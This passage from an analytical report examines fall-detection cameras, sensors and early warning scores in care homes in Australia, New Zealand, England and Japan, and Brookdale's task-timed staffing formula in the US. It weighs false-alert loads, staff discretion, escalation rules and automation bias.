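The system detected less than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021 and 22% between January and March 2022. Even after this improvement, it missed nearly four in five events, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in Crikey (2022) that the technology accurately detected real falls and calls for help. The absence of an alert therefore gave staff almost no information about whether residents were safe.

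### Alerts per day, and the time they took

PwC's count covers both homes and probably all 12 months of the pilot, since PwC describes staff as overwhelmed in the first few months. Twelve thousand alerts over 365 days is about 33 a day, or one every 44 minutes. If the count left out the commissioning phase, the period would be about eight months and the rate 49 a day.

SA Health and the homes had expected up to ten false alerts a day. iTnews says the actual number was triple that, which is right if the ten covered both homes together. If each home expected ten, the excess was much smaller, because each had about 16 a day.

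Any figure for how long each alert took is a guess. Someone had to answer the telephone, walk to the room, look, and go back to what they were doing.

| Minutes per alert | Staff hours in total | Hours a day over 12 months | Hours a day over 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

At five minutes each, the alerts took up about 80 minutes of staff time a day in each home, or less than half an hour a shift. Many of them came from staff crouching beside residents, so they probably bunched at the times when staff were busiest with washing, dressing and lifting, and the load then would have been above the average. InDaily lists staff concerns that answering the alerts affected residents' care and the giving of medicines.

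Ministers and newspapers called the 12,000 alerts false, but PwC described them as "not verified as 'true events'". An alert could not be verified if nobody went to look, so a few of the 12,000 may have been real. For the same reason, "at least one" missed fall is a minimum.

### Who could change what

Care staff had to answer the alerts but had little control over how often they came. They could report problems to the contractor, who could alter the software, but they did not choose the alert threshold and could not add staff to a shift. The monitoring centre could not screen out obvious mistakes. InDaily reports that some new employees did not know the pilot had begun.

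The only control available to floor staff was a pause, introduced partway through the trial, that temporarily switched off the alerts. Crikey reports that staff used it 18 times because of excessive alerts. Neither outlet reports who had to approve a pause or what extra checks staff made during one. Eighteen pauses is not many for 12,000 alerts, so staff may have been reluctant to use the control or had to ask first.

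Management told staff that ten alerts a day was the acceptable maximum, but exceeding it evidently did not stop anything, since the alerts averaged three times that number for a year. SA Health ran both the homes and the pilot, so it could have suspended the calls, changed the triggers or paid for more staff without persuading anyone outside the department.

The governments budgeted A$785,000 for the pilot and spent A$839,564, according to a ministerial answer in South Australian Hansard, so money was not obviously the obstacle. The nurses' union argued for spending on skilled staff instead, in ANMF (SA Branch)'s *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (2022). The union has an interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable after this pilot.

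### Why an unanswered call is not an override

A carer who overrides an alert has some reason to think it is wrong, such as having just seen the resident asleep in bed. If she doesn't respond because she can't leave the person she is lifting, she hasn't judged whether the alert is right. She may be quite willing to believe that someone down the corridor has fallen, but has decided that she is needed most where she is.

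After hundreds of false calls, a carer may assume that the next one is false too. Chris Picton, who was health minister when the evaluation came out, said both that staff were unable to respond to all the alerts and that the system had become the boy who cried wolf. PwC reported that staff were "no longer able to respond to every alert", which suggests workload, and also found alert fatigue, which suggests habit. Both probably contributed. But ignoring calls out of habit is still not a judgement about the resident, because the carer has learned nothing about her.

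If the home records the missed fall as an override, the obvious remedy is to retrain or discipline the carer, but whoever works the next shift will get the same stream of calls. The causes were a trigger that reacted to ordinary nursing, operators who couldn't see the room, and a limit that could be exceeded without consequences. A carer who was free and let the telephone ring would deserve criticism, but a home can only identify that case if it records what its staff were doing at the time.

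Silencing alarms is common well beyond these two homes. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence them. When the practice is this widespread, a home will achieve little by blaming individuals.

Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, distinguish false alarms from "unattainable" ones, which go to a caregiver who is busy or too far away. They tested software that used rules and a large language model to choose which nurse to alert, with 28 residents and four nurses over seven days. Compared with alerting every nurse every time, it cut the average load to 27.5%. Sending an alert to the nearest free person is a good idea, but their rules also discard alerts when the nurse is too far away or the response would take too long. If used carelessly, this would remove unanswered calls from the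 record and leave residents who have fallen without help.

### The federal health department's kinder reading

The federal health department, which helped fund the pilot, thought the critics were overlooking useful findings. In a statement reported by SEN News, a spokeswoman pointed to broad acceptance among the residents, families and staff who took part, and said "these false alerts did not place any residents or staff in danger".

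The claim about acceptance is partly right. PwC found that residents were mostly untroubled by the false alerts, and some were comforted by the extra visits. The staff and families it surveyed were not very worried about privacy. But 16 of the 57 residents or their guardians had not agreed to bedroom recording, so the participants were those most likely to approve. Staff also accepted the cameras more readily than the alerts. Crikey reports that 70% of them saw no improvement in how well they could respond to safety events, and PwC called the number of false alerts unacceptable to staff.

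The claim that nobody was in danger is weaker. Without the cameras, the missed fall would not have set off an alert either, so the system did not necessarily leave that resident worse off. But it could still have harmed other residents by pulling staff away from them, which staff reported happening. PwC found no evidence that the system had improved or worsened the quality or safety of care. With only 57 residents and a system that missed most events, a modest harm could easily have gone undetected, so this finding doesn't show that nobody was in danger.

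SA Health left the equipment in place after the evaluation but did not keep it running.

### How newer sensors perform

The most useful recent test comes from a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) mounted depth cameras on the ceilings of seven residents' rooms. Two researchers who didn't know what the system or the staff had reported reviewed all the recordings to find every fall. Partway through the study, the team updated the software and tested the new version on different residents. One author works for the company that runs the home.

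| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Days of observation | 122 | 145 |
| Falls found on video | 40 | 34 |
| Detected by the system | 16 (40%) | 23 (68%) |
| Reported by staff | 11 (28%) | 10 (29%) |
| False alerts | 15 | 32 |
| False alerts per resident per week | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The system found about twice as many falls as the staff did, which is far better than the South Australian result. The newer version detected more falls but also raised more false alerts. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alerts a day for 57 residents, more than the South Australian homes had expected for both sites.

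About 42% of the updated system's alerts were correct, but these residents fell very often. If residents fell only as often as the average in the Sydney homes, and the detection and false-alert rates stayed the same, only about one alert in 40 would be correct. If Sydney staff miss as many falls as the Japanese staff did, one in 12 would be correct. These are rough estimates, because residents who move around less might set off fewer false alerts.

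Developers' own figures can look much better. *TaFall* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% for a low-resolution heat sensor tested over 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room. A care home can't use that percentage without knowing how often the system makes a decision. One decision every five seconds would mean a false alarm in each room about every five days. If the system made a decision on each of the 20 readings it can take per second, the same rate would mean 22 false alarms per room per day. *TaFall* warns that a rate of 2% can produce dozens of alerts a day. The sensor also detected all 25 falls in a bathroom test, but those falls were staged.

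A much larger scheme put about 800 AI ceiling lights into 79 English care homes. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* (2026) presents an evaluation commissioned by the scheme's NHS funder. The reported reduction is encouraging, but the scheme gave priority to the homes at greatest risk, and homes chosen after a bad period tend to improve anyway. The university's slides also mention a "reported 100% accuracy" in detecting falls, but that figure can't be used to predict how many false alerts staff will get per shift. The 2025 review *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* concluded that the evidence did not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries.

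Response times are harder to find. The hospital review *Watching without walls* (2026) includes one AI sensor with a median response time of 21 seconds, but hospital wards generally have more staff close by than care homes do at night.

*Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* (Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 units that used night-time monitoring, such as motion detectors or sensor floors, with 18 that did not. After adjustment for other differences, a typical monitored unit of 24 residents had about half a worker fewer on duty each night. Each night worker spent 45 minutes more on direct care, though with fewer workers the residents may not have received more care overall. Staff liked being able to skip unnecessary rounds, which let residents sleep, but complained of late and false alarms. The researchers warn that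 enough nurses must be present to help when someone falls, whatever technology the home uses.

### What to settle before the first alert

In *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care*, Slater (2022) asked what margin of error was acceptable and whether false alarms detracted from care. Slater was writing seven months after the pilot ended, for an older people's organisation that had supported it. A home should answer these questions before it connects a system to its staff. The easiest way is to run the system for some weeks without alerting carers, while a project nurse compares the alerts with what really happened. PwC recommended more testing of this general sort, and in South Australia it would have exposed the false alerts caused by bin liners and kneeling nurses.

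The home can then set a limit on alerts per shift, which should depend on what the smallest shift, usually the night shift, can manage. If the staff on duty can spare 15 minutes between them and each alert takes five, the limit is three. If alerts exceed the limit, the manager should automatically be required to change the settings, add someone to the shift or stop the alerts.

Someone on every shift also needs the authority to switch the system off, and everyone should know who that is. The nurse or senior carer in charge is the natural choice, because a manager at home can't see how the alerts are affecting the shift. A pause should have an end time. The English ceiling lights have a similar feature. Closing a fall alert pauses detection in that room for 15 minutes unless staff choose a longer time, according to product notes published by Lancaster University.

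The danger of pausing the system depends on what the home stopped doing when it adopted it. The South Australian cameras missed most events, so switching them off removed little protection. A home that has dropped its night rounds because it trusts the sensors must restart the rounds whenever the sensors are off.

If nobody answers an alert within a couple of minutes, the call should go to a second person in the building, then to an on-call manager who can send help. Letting the monitoring centre check a picture before or during these calls would also be useful. A stick figure or depth image might be enough to tell a nurse on one knee from a resident on the floor, and would expose less than ordinary video, but residents would have to agree to strangers seeing it. If an alert still goes unanswered, the home should record it as unanswered, along with how many staff were on duty and what they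 were doing.

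## Early warning of acute illness in New Zealand and other care homes

New Zealand care homes are now trying nearly the reverse of the South Australian pilot, in which a machine raised the alarm and a carer had to check it. In New Zealand, a care assistant raises the alarm and a nurse checks it with a scoring chart. The chart is part of the Deterioration Early Warning System (DEWS), which a first group of homes began using in April 2026. DEWS is a fixed rule. Its designers, Julie Daltrey and Michal Boyd of the University of Auckland, chose the signs and points in advance, and software versions only reproduce the paper forms.

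The Health Quality and Safety Commission, a government agency, is introducing an early warning system for deterioration in New Zealand care homes. The rollout began with 122 homes, which house about a quarter of the country's aged care residents, according to the Commission's April update, *Deterioration Early Warning System* (2026). By June, 104 homes were using the system in their daily work, and around 200 more should follow from March 2027, according to the Commission's *Deterioration Early Warning System (DEWS)*. McBeth (2026), in *Aged Care facilities adopt ‘world-leading’ digital Deterioration Early Warning System*, reported that all but one of the first homes would use a digital version, which sends alerts automatically.

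### From a checklist to a telephone call

ANZCTR's *Testing the Deterioration Early Warning System (DEWS) for residential aged care* (2024), the registry entry for a feasibility study, gives the clearest description of the tools. A care assistant checks each resident for nine signs once a shift, three times a day. Assistants can notice these signs while washing, dressing or feeding someone, and any one of them is enough to bring a nurse.

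The nurse then examines the resident, takes vital signs such as temperature and pulse, and fills in a chart that uses colours and numbers to show how urgent each finding is. The chart follows Te Whare Tapa Whā, a Māori model that compares health to a house with physical, mental, family and spiritual walls. The total score places the resident in an urgency category, which determines how the case is escalated. The nurse uses a third form to hand over to a doctor, nurse practitioner or hospital, giving the background and a recommendation as well as the score.

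How quickly someone must respond depends on the category, but the Health Quality and Safety Commission's public description of DEWS gives no times. The study homes had to set up their own escalation arrangements before they started, which makes sense because a rural home with one visiting doctor can't promise the same response times as a city home. *Acute deterioration* (2023), the Commission's guide for nurses, predates DEWS but gives some idea of the timing. A nurse who finds something life-threatening calls for help immediately. Otherwise the nurse finishes the assessment, reports the problem to a doctor or nurse practitioner, and agrees with them how often to monitor the resident. If the resident then gets worse, or has not improved within 24 to 48 hours, the nurse escalates again.

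It is less clear how much choice the nurse has. ANZCTR's entry calls the escalation pathway "mandatory". But *Spotting changes early* (2026), by Metlifecare, a company that took part in the trial, describes the nurse using the tool together with clinical judgement to decide between further monitoring, a call to the doctor and hospital treatment. Both accounts could be true if the nurse must respond but may choose how. A home should state in writing how much choice the nurse has. Otherwise, a nurse may treat the pathway as advice while the manager expects it to be followed, and they may not find out until a resident has died.

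### How well the signs predict hospital or death

The evidence for simple, observable signs comes partly from *Association of Clinical Indicators of Acute Deterioration and Morbidity and Mortality* (Daltrey, Boyd and colleagues, 2025). The study examined the last routine assessment of 5,238 New Zealand care home residents who died in 2015. In the seven days after that assessment, 531 residents (10%) went to an emergency department, entered hospital or died. Nine findings were still associated with those events after the researchers adjusted for the others.

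Daltrey and colleagues report odds ratios from about 1.4 for daily pain to 8 for being largely asleep or unresponsive. Their counts can also be used to calculate how six of the nine findings would have performed as alarms on their own.

| Finding at the last assessment | Residents who had it | Share of them with an event within a week | Share of all events it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
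| Largely asleep or unresponsive | 109 | 67% | 14% |
| One meal a day or fewer | 673 | 27% | 34% |
| Easily distracted, unlike usual | 357 | 26% | 18% |
| Breathless at rest | 423 | 21% | 16% |
| Daily pain | 1,011 | 17% | 32% |
| Decline in everyday activities | 2,586 | 15% | 74% |

Being largely asleep is an obvious sign that a resident is in trouble, but a home that waited for it would miss 86% of the events. Checking for a decline in everyday activities would catch three-quarters of them, but half of all the residents had that sign. If it alone were enough to call a nurse, the nurse would have to visit half the residents every shift. The checklist can only work if assistants report recent changes and leave out what has been true for months. Bupa, a large provider, describes it that way in eHealthNews.nz's *Bupa Implementing Digital Deterioration Early Warning Tool for Aged Care* (2025),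 saying that a concern goes to the nurse if the assistant notes a change.

These percentages are too high for an ordinary group of residents, because everybody in the study was in the last year of life. The study also had nothing to say about the sign that care staff mention most. Its database had no item matching "seems different to usual", and no vital signs either. Metlifecare lists a carer's instinctive sense that something isn't right among the things DEWS can capture, but this study can't show whether that instinct is any good. (The nine findings may not be the same as the nine items on the checklist. Bupa gives increased fatigue as an example of what assistants look for, and fatigue dropped out of the final analysis.)

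### Five homes and no comparison group

Five homes tested DEWS from June to October 2024, according to the Health Quality and Safety Commission (2024), though Metlifecare puts the number at seven. The Commission's *Deterioration Early Warning System (DEWS) recommended for use in aged residential care* (2025) called the system effective in supporting timely identification and response. That conclusion is stronger than the study could support, because the study had no control group and mainly tested whether homes could use the system.

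The providers' claims go further. Metlifecare reports fewer hospital transfers. Bupa's *World-first digital deterioration early warning system in aged care* (2026) reports fewer falls and pressure injuries at its pilot home, less use of restraint, and less need for on-call clinical support. These reports may be true, but a home that volunteers for a study, trains its staff and meets the researchers every fortnight would probably improve in some way even if the warning system itself had no effect.

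The study also excluded homes with fewer than 50 beds and those whose doctor had worked with them for less than a year. More than half of New Zealand's homes belong to small owner-operators, some of which will have had neither the beds nor the spare staff to take part. Success in the five homes is therefore weak evidence of success in a 30-bed home with one nurse.

The rollout itself could provide better evidence. The Health Quality and Safety Commission requires participating homes to collect baseline data, audit their use of the tools weekly and report outcomes monthly. Because homes are joining in waves, researchers could compare those using DEWS with those still waiting. The comparison would be imperfect, since the keenest homes joined first, but much better than a before-and-after account from a single home.

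### Working out a NEWS2 score

British homes that use the National Early Warning Score mostly use its 2017 version, NEWS2. Take a woman of 87 who has eaten little all day and is breathing a bit fast:

| Measurement | Her reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
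| Consciousness | Alert, no new confusion | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.4°C | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

A total score of 5 warrants an urgent clinical review, and a score of 7 warrants an emergency response. No single reading looks alarming, and the score is useful because it adds up small abnormalities that a busy person might dismiss one at a time.

The consciousness line can matter more than all the others. New confusion scores 3 points, which would take a resident from 5 to 8 and from an urgent review to an emergency. If she has dementia, someone has to know whether she is more confused than she was yesterday. A care assistant who has looked after her for two years can tell, but an agency nurse on a first night shift probably can't, so a score meant to be objective depends heavily on the assistant's opinion.

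The limits are also open to dispute. The Commission's 2023 guide gives ranges that indicate acute deterioration in a care home resident. This woman's temperature is her only reading within those ranges, and it scores no points under NEWS2. Her breathing, oxygen, blood pressure and pulse produced all 5 points, but they are on the safe side of the guide's limits. The guide acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on normal ranges for older people in care, and recommends comparing each reading with the resident's own baseline. The Health Quality and Safety Commission's *Implementation of the Deterioration Early Warning System (DEWS) in Aged Residential Care* (2025) warned hospital teams that DEWS has different thresholds from the hospital scores. A doctor used to hospital scores could therefore misread a DEWS score over the telephone.

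The review by Barker and colleagues does little to settle the matter. There are also few good figures on how often care staff carry out the response required for a given score. In a New Zealand hospital, *A single centre audit of early warning scores* found that 20 of the 23 patients who met the criteria for an emergency team call got one. That is a respectable result, but the team was already on site. The weekly DEWS audits could provide the missing figures if they record whether and when a nurse came, as well as whether the assistant completed the checklist.

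### Who may change the limits

Some residents have abnormal readings all the time. A man with chronic lung disease may live with an oxygen saturation of 90%, which always scores 3 on the usual NEWS2 oxygen scale. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for such people, on which 90% scores 0. A clinician competent to make the decision must authorise and record the switch, so care assistants can't change scales themselves just to lower a high score.

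RESTORE2, an English tool built around NEWS2, takes a less drastic approach to the same problem. The Health Innovation Network's *RESTORE2 Resource Pack* (2023) describes a box for recording what is normal for the resident. The box doesn't change the points, but it gives anyone reading the score a baseline to compare it with.

Metlifecare says DEWS can also be adjusted for residents with stable long-term conditions, to avoid unnecessary alarm, but its account doesn't mention who makes the adjustment. The doctor or nurse practitioner should make it, with a date for reviewing it, because widening a resident's limits affects more than the single evening affected when a nurse dismisses one alert. It prevents every future alert that would have fallen between the old and new limits, including any that would have been correct.

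### When a carer is worried and the score is low

The Commission's 2023 guide notes that changes in behaviour and function often appear before vital signs change, and that abnormal vital signs may come late. A carer who thinks a resident is "not herself" may therefore be noticing illness that the score does not yet show. Under the guide, nurses must assess whatever care staff or family members report to them. DEWS makes this routine, since the nurse comes once a single sign is ticked, before anyone calculates a score.

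In England, who decides depends on which instructions a home follows. Care Docs' *Introduction to NEWS2*, a software company's summary, says concern about a person should always override the score if an attending healthcare professional thinks escalation is necessary. That rule works in a hospital, but a residential home may have no healthcare professional attending at night. The chart in Gold Standards Framework's *RESTORE2* suits a care home better because it counts a worry raised by a carer, a relative or the resident as a possible sign of deterioration. It also tells staff to call 999 immediately for a suspected stroke, heart attack or cardiac arrest, without working out a score. Homes whose staff don't take measurements can still use the signs of deterioration, and HCPA's *Recognising deterioration in residents policy*, a template for English homes, applies to those staff too.

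Hospitals have gone further. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Action 8.06* includes worry among staff, patients or families in the criteria for escalating care. Martha's Rule, an English patient safety initiative described in the NIHR PSRC Network's *MR survey protocol* (2026), allows any member of staff to ask a different team for an urgent review at any hour if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

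A care home usually has no other team to call, so if an assistant reports a worry and the nurse looks in briefly and disagrees, the assistant has no one else to turn to unless the home has arranged it. Telling staff to "speak up" achieves little unless the home also gives assistants a phone number for someone outside the shift, such as an on-call senior nurse or the out-of-hours doctor, which they may ring without asking permission.

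### Escalating for someone who does not want hospital

A resident's advance wishes affect what happens after staff escalate a concern, but staff still need to escalate it. Daltrey and colleagues point out that, whatever an advance directive contains, somebody must first recognise that the person has become acutely ill. A woman who has refused hospital still needs someone to find out why she is breathless and to treat her distress.

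Two New South Wales documents set out the registered nurse's next steps. In Palliative Care NSW's *Instructions for use of the ACD ACP Telephone Prompt Sheet* (2026), the nurse first finds the resident's advance care directive or plan and checks the recorded wishes. If they match one of the listed examples, the home can provide the care and no ambulance is needed. One example, in Palliative Care NSW's *ACD ACP Telephone Advice Sheet* (2026), is a preference for staying in the care home, including at the end of life. The nurse then speaks to the person responsible for the resident's decisions, reminds them of the resident's wishes and promises comfort measures. The nurse still arranges a review by a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a local geriatric team.

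Under RESTORE2, staff should similarly read the score alongside the resident's care plan and any agreed limits of treatment. So staff do not override the score when they keep a resident who scores 8 in the home, as she asked, just as they do not override a high fall score when they let a resident walk to the dining room.

Advance directives still need interpreting. Someone who wrote that she did not want hospital treatment for pneumonia may well want it for a broken hip, because surgery could relieve the pain. If she is able to decide at the time, her answer then counts for more than the form. The Commission's guide has nurses check whether the person can take part in the decision, and warns that delirium (sudden confusion caused by illness) can reduce that ability.

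### Software that reads the care notes

Machine-learning models could detect deterioration without adding to staff checklists. The best-known aged care example in Australia comes from RMIT University and Telstra Health. Digital Health CRC, a research partner, calls Telstra Health the country's largest home-grown supplier of aged care software. The tool searches residents' electronic records, including free text, for 36 indicators of physical, mental and functional decline. The records include assessments, observation charts and progress notes, as The Express Tribune's *AI-powered tool predicts health risks in aged care* reports, and the Telstra system the tool works with is in more than 360 facilities. The tool sorts residents by a frailty index and raises alerts for the risk of falls, depression and death.

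"AI-powered" may overstate the role of AI. A frailty index is traditionally just the proportion of listed problems that a person has, which anyone could calculate by hand. The harder part, and the one most likely to involve a learned model, is recognising those problems in carers' typed notes.

RMIT University's *Trailblazing digital health collaboration to improve aged care wins national prize* describes the tool as reliably detecting deterioration. A home cannot tell from this description how many alerts staff will get per shift or how many will be correct. The developers validated the tool themselves, and Telstra Health helped to fund the project, according to RMIT University's *Predicting resident deterioration and acute care needs in aged care*. No independent test in care homes appears to have been published. Outsiders can at least scrutinise the fall model in the Sydney homes, because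 its developers published the weights and error rates.

A tool like this also depends on what staff have already noticed and written down. If an assistant writes "off her food, very sleepy", the software may find the note and raise an alert, which is useful if the nurse never read the note. But the alert is then based largely on the assistant's observation, so a nurse who treats the note and the alert as two separate warnings is counting one observation twice. If nobody wrote anything because the shift was short of staff, an unwell resident may get a low risk score.

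An alert for the risk of death needs a different response from an alert for acute illness. It may be a good reason to ask a resident what she would want if she became seriously ill, but not to call an ambulance.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Being allowed to disagree with a score does little good if people stop disagreeing once they have seen it. In the experiment closest to care home work, published in 2025, Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past patient cases and asked them to recognise which patients were heading for an emergency. Some participants saw an AI prediction, some saw an explanation of the patient's data, and some saw both. With every version, participants did better where the AI was most accurate and worse where it was most misleading.

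Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured the effect in 2023, with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who were diagnosing written cases of acute breathing failure. Without a model's predictions, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised that by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Showing the clinicians which part of the X-ray the biased model had relied on restored only about 2 of those points, which could have been due to chance.

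Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 German experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

None of these people worked in a care home. Care staff might resist bad advice better, since they know the resident and can check on her. They might also resist it less, because care assistants have less training and standing than radiologists, and even the radiologists resisted it poorly. Either way, a home shouldn't rely on explanations or a reminder to "use your judgement" to solve the problem.

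A more promising approach is to record the human observation first. DEWS does this, though perhaps nobody designed it to prevent automation bias. The assistant records what has changed before there is a score. A home with a learned model could copy this by having the nurse note "worried" or "not worried" before opening the alert. This would take a few seconds, and the home could later check how often the nurse and the model disagreed and which was right. Whether it reduces errors in care homes is untested.

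### Raising an alarm and standing one down

The practices in these homes suggest a rule that anyone may escalate despite a reassuring score, but staff may stand down an alert only after a qualified person has assessed the resident and set a time to check again. Standing down has the stricter requirement because a missed infection can kill, while an unnecessary assessment takes up part of a nurse's evening.

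In a home of 60 residents using a checklist like the one in DEWS, assistants would complete 180 checklists a day. If one in 20 has a sign ticked, which is only a guess, and each assessment takes 20 minutes, nurses would spend three hours a day on nine assessments. At the rough rate of one new illness a day per 200 residents, somebody in this home would fall ill about every three days, so nurses would do about 30 assessments for each new illness.

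So 29 out of 30 alerts would be stood down. If each of those residents also gets a five-minute recheck, that adds about 45 minutes a day. Nearly four hours is a lot, though the nurse would have spent some of that time looking at unwell residents anyway. If assistants tick signs three times as often, the rule will become unworkable, and alert fatigue will lead nurses to sign off alerts from the office. The home would then have to tighten the checklist.

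The recheck matters because a correct assessment can be out of date within hours. In Care Docs' summary of NEWS2, staff repeat the measurements at least every four to six hours for a total score of 1 to 4, and every 12 hours for a total of 0. The New Zealand guide's limit of 24 to 48 hours is for a resident who already has a plan and isn't improving, and is too long for one whose alert a nurse has just dismissed.

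The strongest objection to the rule is that it will send frail people to hospital against their wishes. A night in an emergency department can frighten someone with dementia and may leave them weaker. Overriding the score upward is cautious only if the resident benefits from what follows, so the rule should give everyone the right to ask for an assessment but leave the decision on a transfer to a qualified person who has checked the resident's wishes. In an obvious emergency, however, anyone should be able to call an ambulance.

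With that division, easier escalation need not mean more transfers. Metlifecare's report of fewer transfers supports this only weakly, because it had no comparison group. New Zealand homes have to pay ambulance costs, according to ANZCTR's entry, so managers have a financial reason to discourage calls. An assistant who calls an ambulance in good faith shouldn't have to justify the cost.

The rule is hardest to follow in a home with no nurse at night. Australia has required a registered nurse on site around the clock since July 2023, but many British and American homes have nobody on site at night who is qualified to dismiss an alert. On the guess above, the 60-resident home would have three alerts a night. It would be unreasonable to make care assistants call an ambulance for each one, but the rule would have no effect if they could dismiss alerts themselves.

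The workable answer is a nurse or doctor on the telephone, whom several homes could share. The assistant describes the resident, takes whatever measurements the home has trained her to take, and reads out the care plan. The clinician decides, and sets an earlier recheck than a nurse at the bedside would need, because a telephone assessment misses things. This applies to advance directives too. Deciding that tonight's illness is the sort for which a resident refused hospital is a clinical and legal judgement, and an assistant shouldn't have to make it alone at three in the morning. (The law may also limit what unlicensed staff can decide, as California's 2026 bills show.)

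If no clinician answers within the agreed time, the assistant should call the emergency services, and some residents who could have stayed in the home will go to hospital. The provider should count these transfers, which result from having no nurse, when deciding whether it can afford night cover. If the recheck time passes and nobody has looked at the resident, the alert should become active again.

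## Brookdale's staffing formula and the managers who disputed it

Brookdale Senior Living, the largest assisted living operator in the United States, forecasts staffing with a formula called Service Alignment, and a number of its managers complained that its forecasts were too low. Much of the public account comes from The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024), which drew on court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees. A nurse who disagrees with a risk score can usually act on her own judgement the same day, but a manager who thinks a staffing forecast is too low has to find the money for another carer, and someone else often controls that money.

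### From timed tasks to a number of carers

Alterra Healthcare, which later merged into Brookdale, devised the system in the early 2000s. Executives used stopwatches to time carers making beds, changing soiled briefs and doing other routine jobs. Brookdale extended the system to all its homes between 2013 and 2016.

Staff assess each resident and list the tasks she needs help with. Service Alignment gives each task a standard time, adds up the minutes for everyone in the building on a given shift, and converts the total into a number of employees. Service Alignment follows a fixed rule, and nothing in the published descriptions involves learning from data, although the AI Incident Database's *Algorithmic Staffing Failures Linked to Resident Deaths at Leading Assisted-Living Chain Brookdale* lists it as an AI system.

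Andrew Smith, then Brookdale's chief executive, told financial analysts in 2013 that avoiding overstaffing was a major aim of the system. In a statement to Senior Housing News, however, Brookdale said that Service Alignment identifies best practices, sets no maximum, and leaves local leaders free to adjust staffing to residents' needs.

### How a correct sum can give too few carers

Suppose a home has 30 residents, and each carer works 450 minutes in an evening shift. All the numbers in this example are invented, though some follow reported cases.

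| One evening shift (invented figures) | Minutes |
|---|---|
| 20 residents without dementia, 24 minutes each | 480 |
| 10 residents with dementia, 42 minutes each | 420 |
| Total in the formula | 900 |
| Five showers for residents with dementia that take 45 minutes, not the standard 20 | +125 |
| A small lift, which adds 10 minutes to the dinner trip for each of 12 residents | +120 |
| Omitted tasks, such as writing notes and talking to families | +180 |
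| Total the carers really need | 1,325 |

The formula gives exactly two carers, but the work needs 2.9, so the home should have three. With two, about seven hours of work each evening goes undone or gets rushed. A manager who checked the arithmetic would find no errors in it.

The shower times are based on a report in The Washington Post of a 20-minute allowance at a home near Fort Worth. Former managers said showering someone with dementia could take two or three times as long as showering other residents. The 180 minutes are 20% of the formula's total. *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities* (Gordon and Vu, 2023), a briefing by lawyers for an industry association, describes a court order in which one chain agreed to add that percentage for notes, conversations and similar work.

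A total of minutes also doesn't account for where carers have to be. If the 30 residents live in two buildings and need only 400 minutes of help overnight, the formula allocates one carer, so one building is always without a carer. At a Brookdale site in New Port Richey, Florida, the formula reportedly allocated fewer carers than there were buildings.

The formula can also overestimate the staff time needed, because a carer can walk two residents to dinner together. Brookdale made this point in court against an expert who had added up task times. A home therefore can't correct the forecast just by adding a fixed percentage, and somebody has to watch the work in that building.

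Timesheets are a poor substitute for watching carers work. In 2016 a night worker in Jensen Beach, Florida, told Brookdale's internal tip line that short-staffed colleagues were using wet wipes on residents instead of showering them. Carers who do that finish within the allotted minutes, so their timesheets make the formula look accurate.

If a resident's care regularly took longer than the standard time, Brookdale's remedy was to reassess her, which could raise her fees. At one home, residents with special cognitive or psychological needs paid an extra $468 to $703 a month for an average of about 14 extra minutes of care a day, or about seven hours a month at $67 to $100 an hour. Saralyn Kerrigan, who ran a Brookdale building in Connecticut, said many employees found it hard to keep raising prices for people they looked after every day. As a result, some of the information that would have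 corrected the forecast probably never reached it.

### What managers asked for, and who could grant it

Managers mostly asked for more hours, or for an exception to an assumption that did not fit their building. The clearest success was in Chicago, where tiny lifts meant more trips to dinner than the formula allowed for. The manager could point out the error but needed the company to correct it. A former manager of the building said Brookdale sent someone to time the trips and then restored the earlier staffing level.

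Greg Brown, who took over a Denver home in 2019, resigned after three months. He said he left because the formula did not account for the home's four separate buildings. Patricia McNeal, who ran a home in Jacksonville, Florida, said she repeatedly asked for more staff. Brookdale sent people several times to help reassess her residents, but she said the home never got more hours. During the pandemic she scheduled extra workers as "training" staff without approval, and Brookdale fired her. According to documents, the company accused her of failing to "demonstrate good stewardship to the company's resources".

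Brookdale calls McNeal's account inaccurate and won't discuss her employment. Other former employees said that managers who exceeded the forecast had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who exceeded it repeatedly risked losing part of their bonus. Brookdale says this is also inaccurate.

Both versions could be true if managers were free to add a carer to a shift but had to answer for the cost at the end of the month. They would then have had discretion, as Brookdale says, but been unable to use it in practice, as the managers say. McNeal's dismissal counts against the company's version because the reason it gave was about money. The dismissal would be stronger evidence if she had scheduled the workers openly, since many employers would object to a false entry on the rota.

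### The deaths in Jacksonville and Destin

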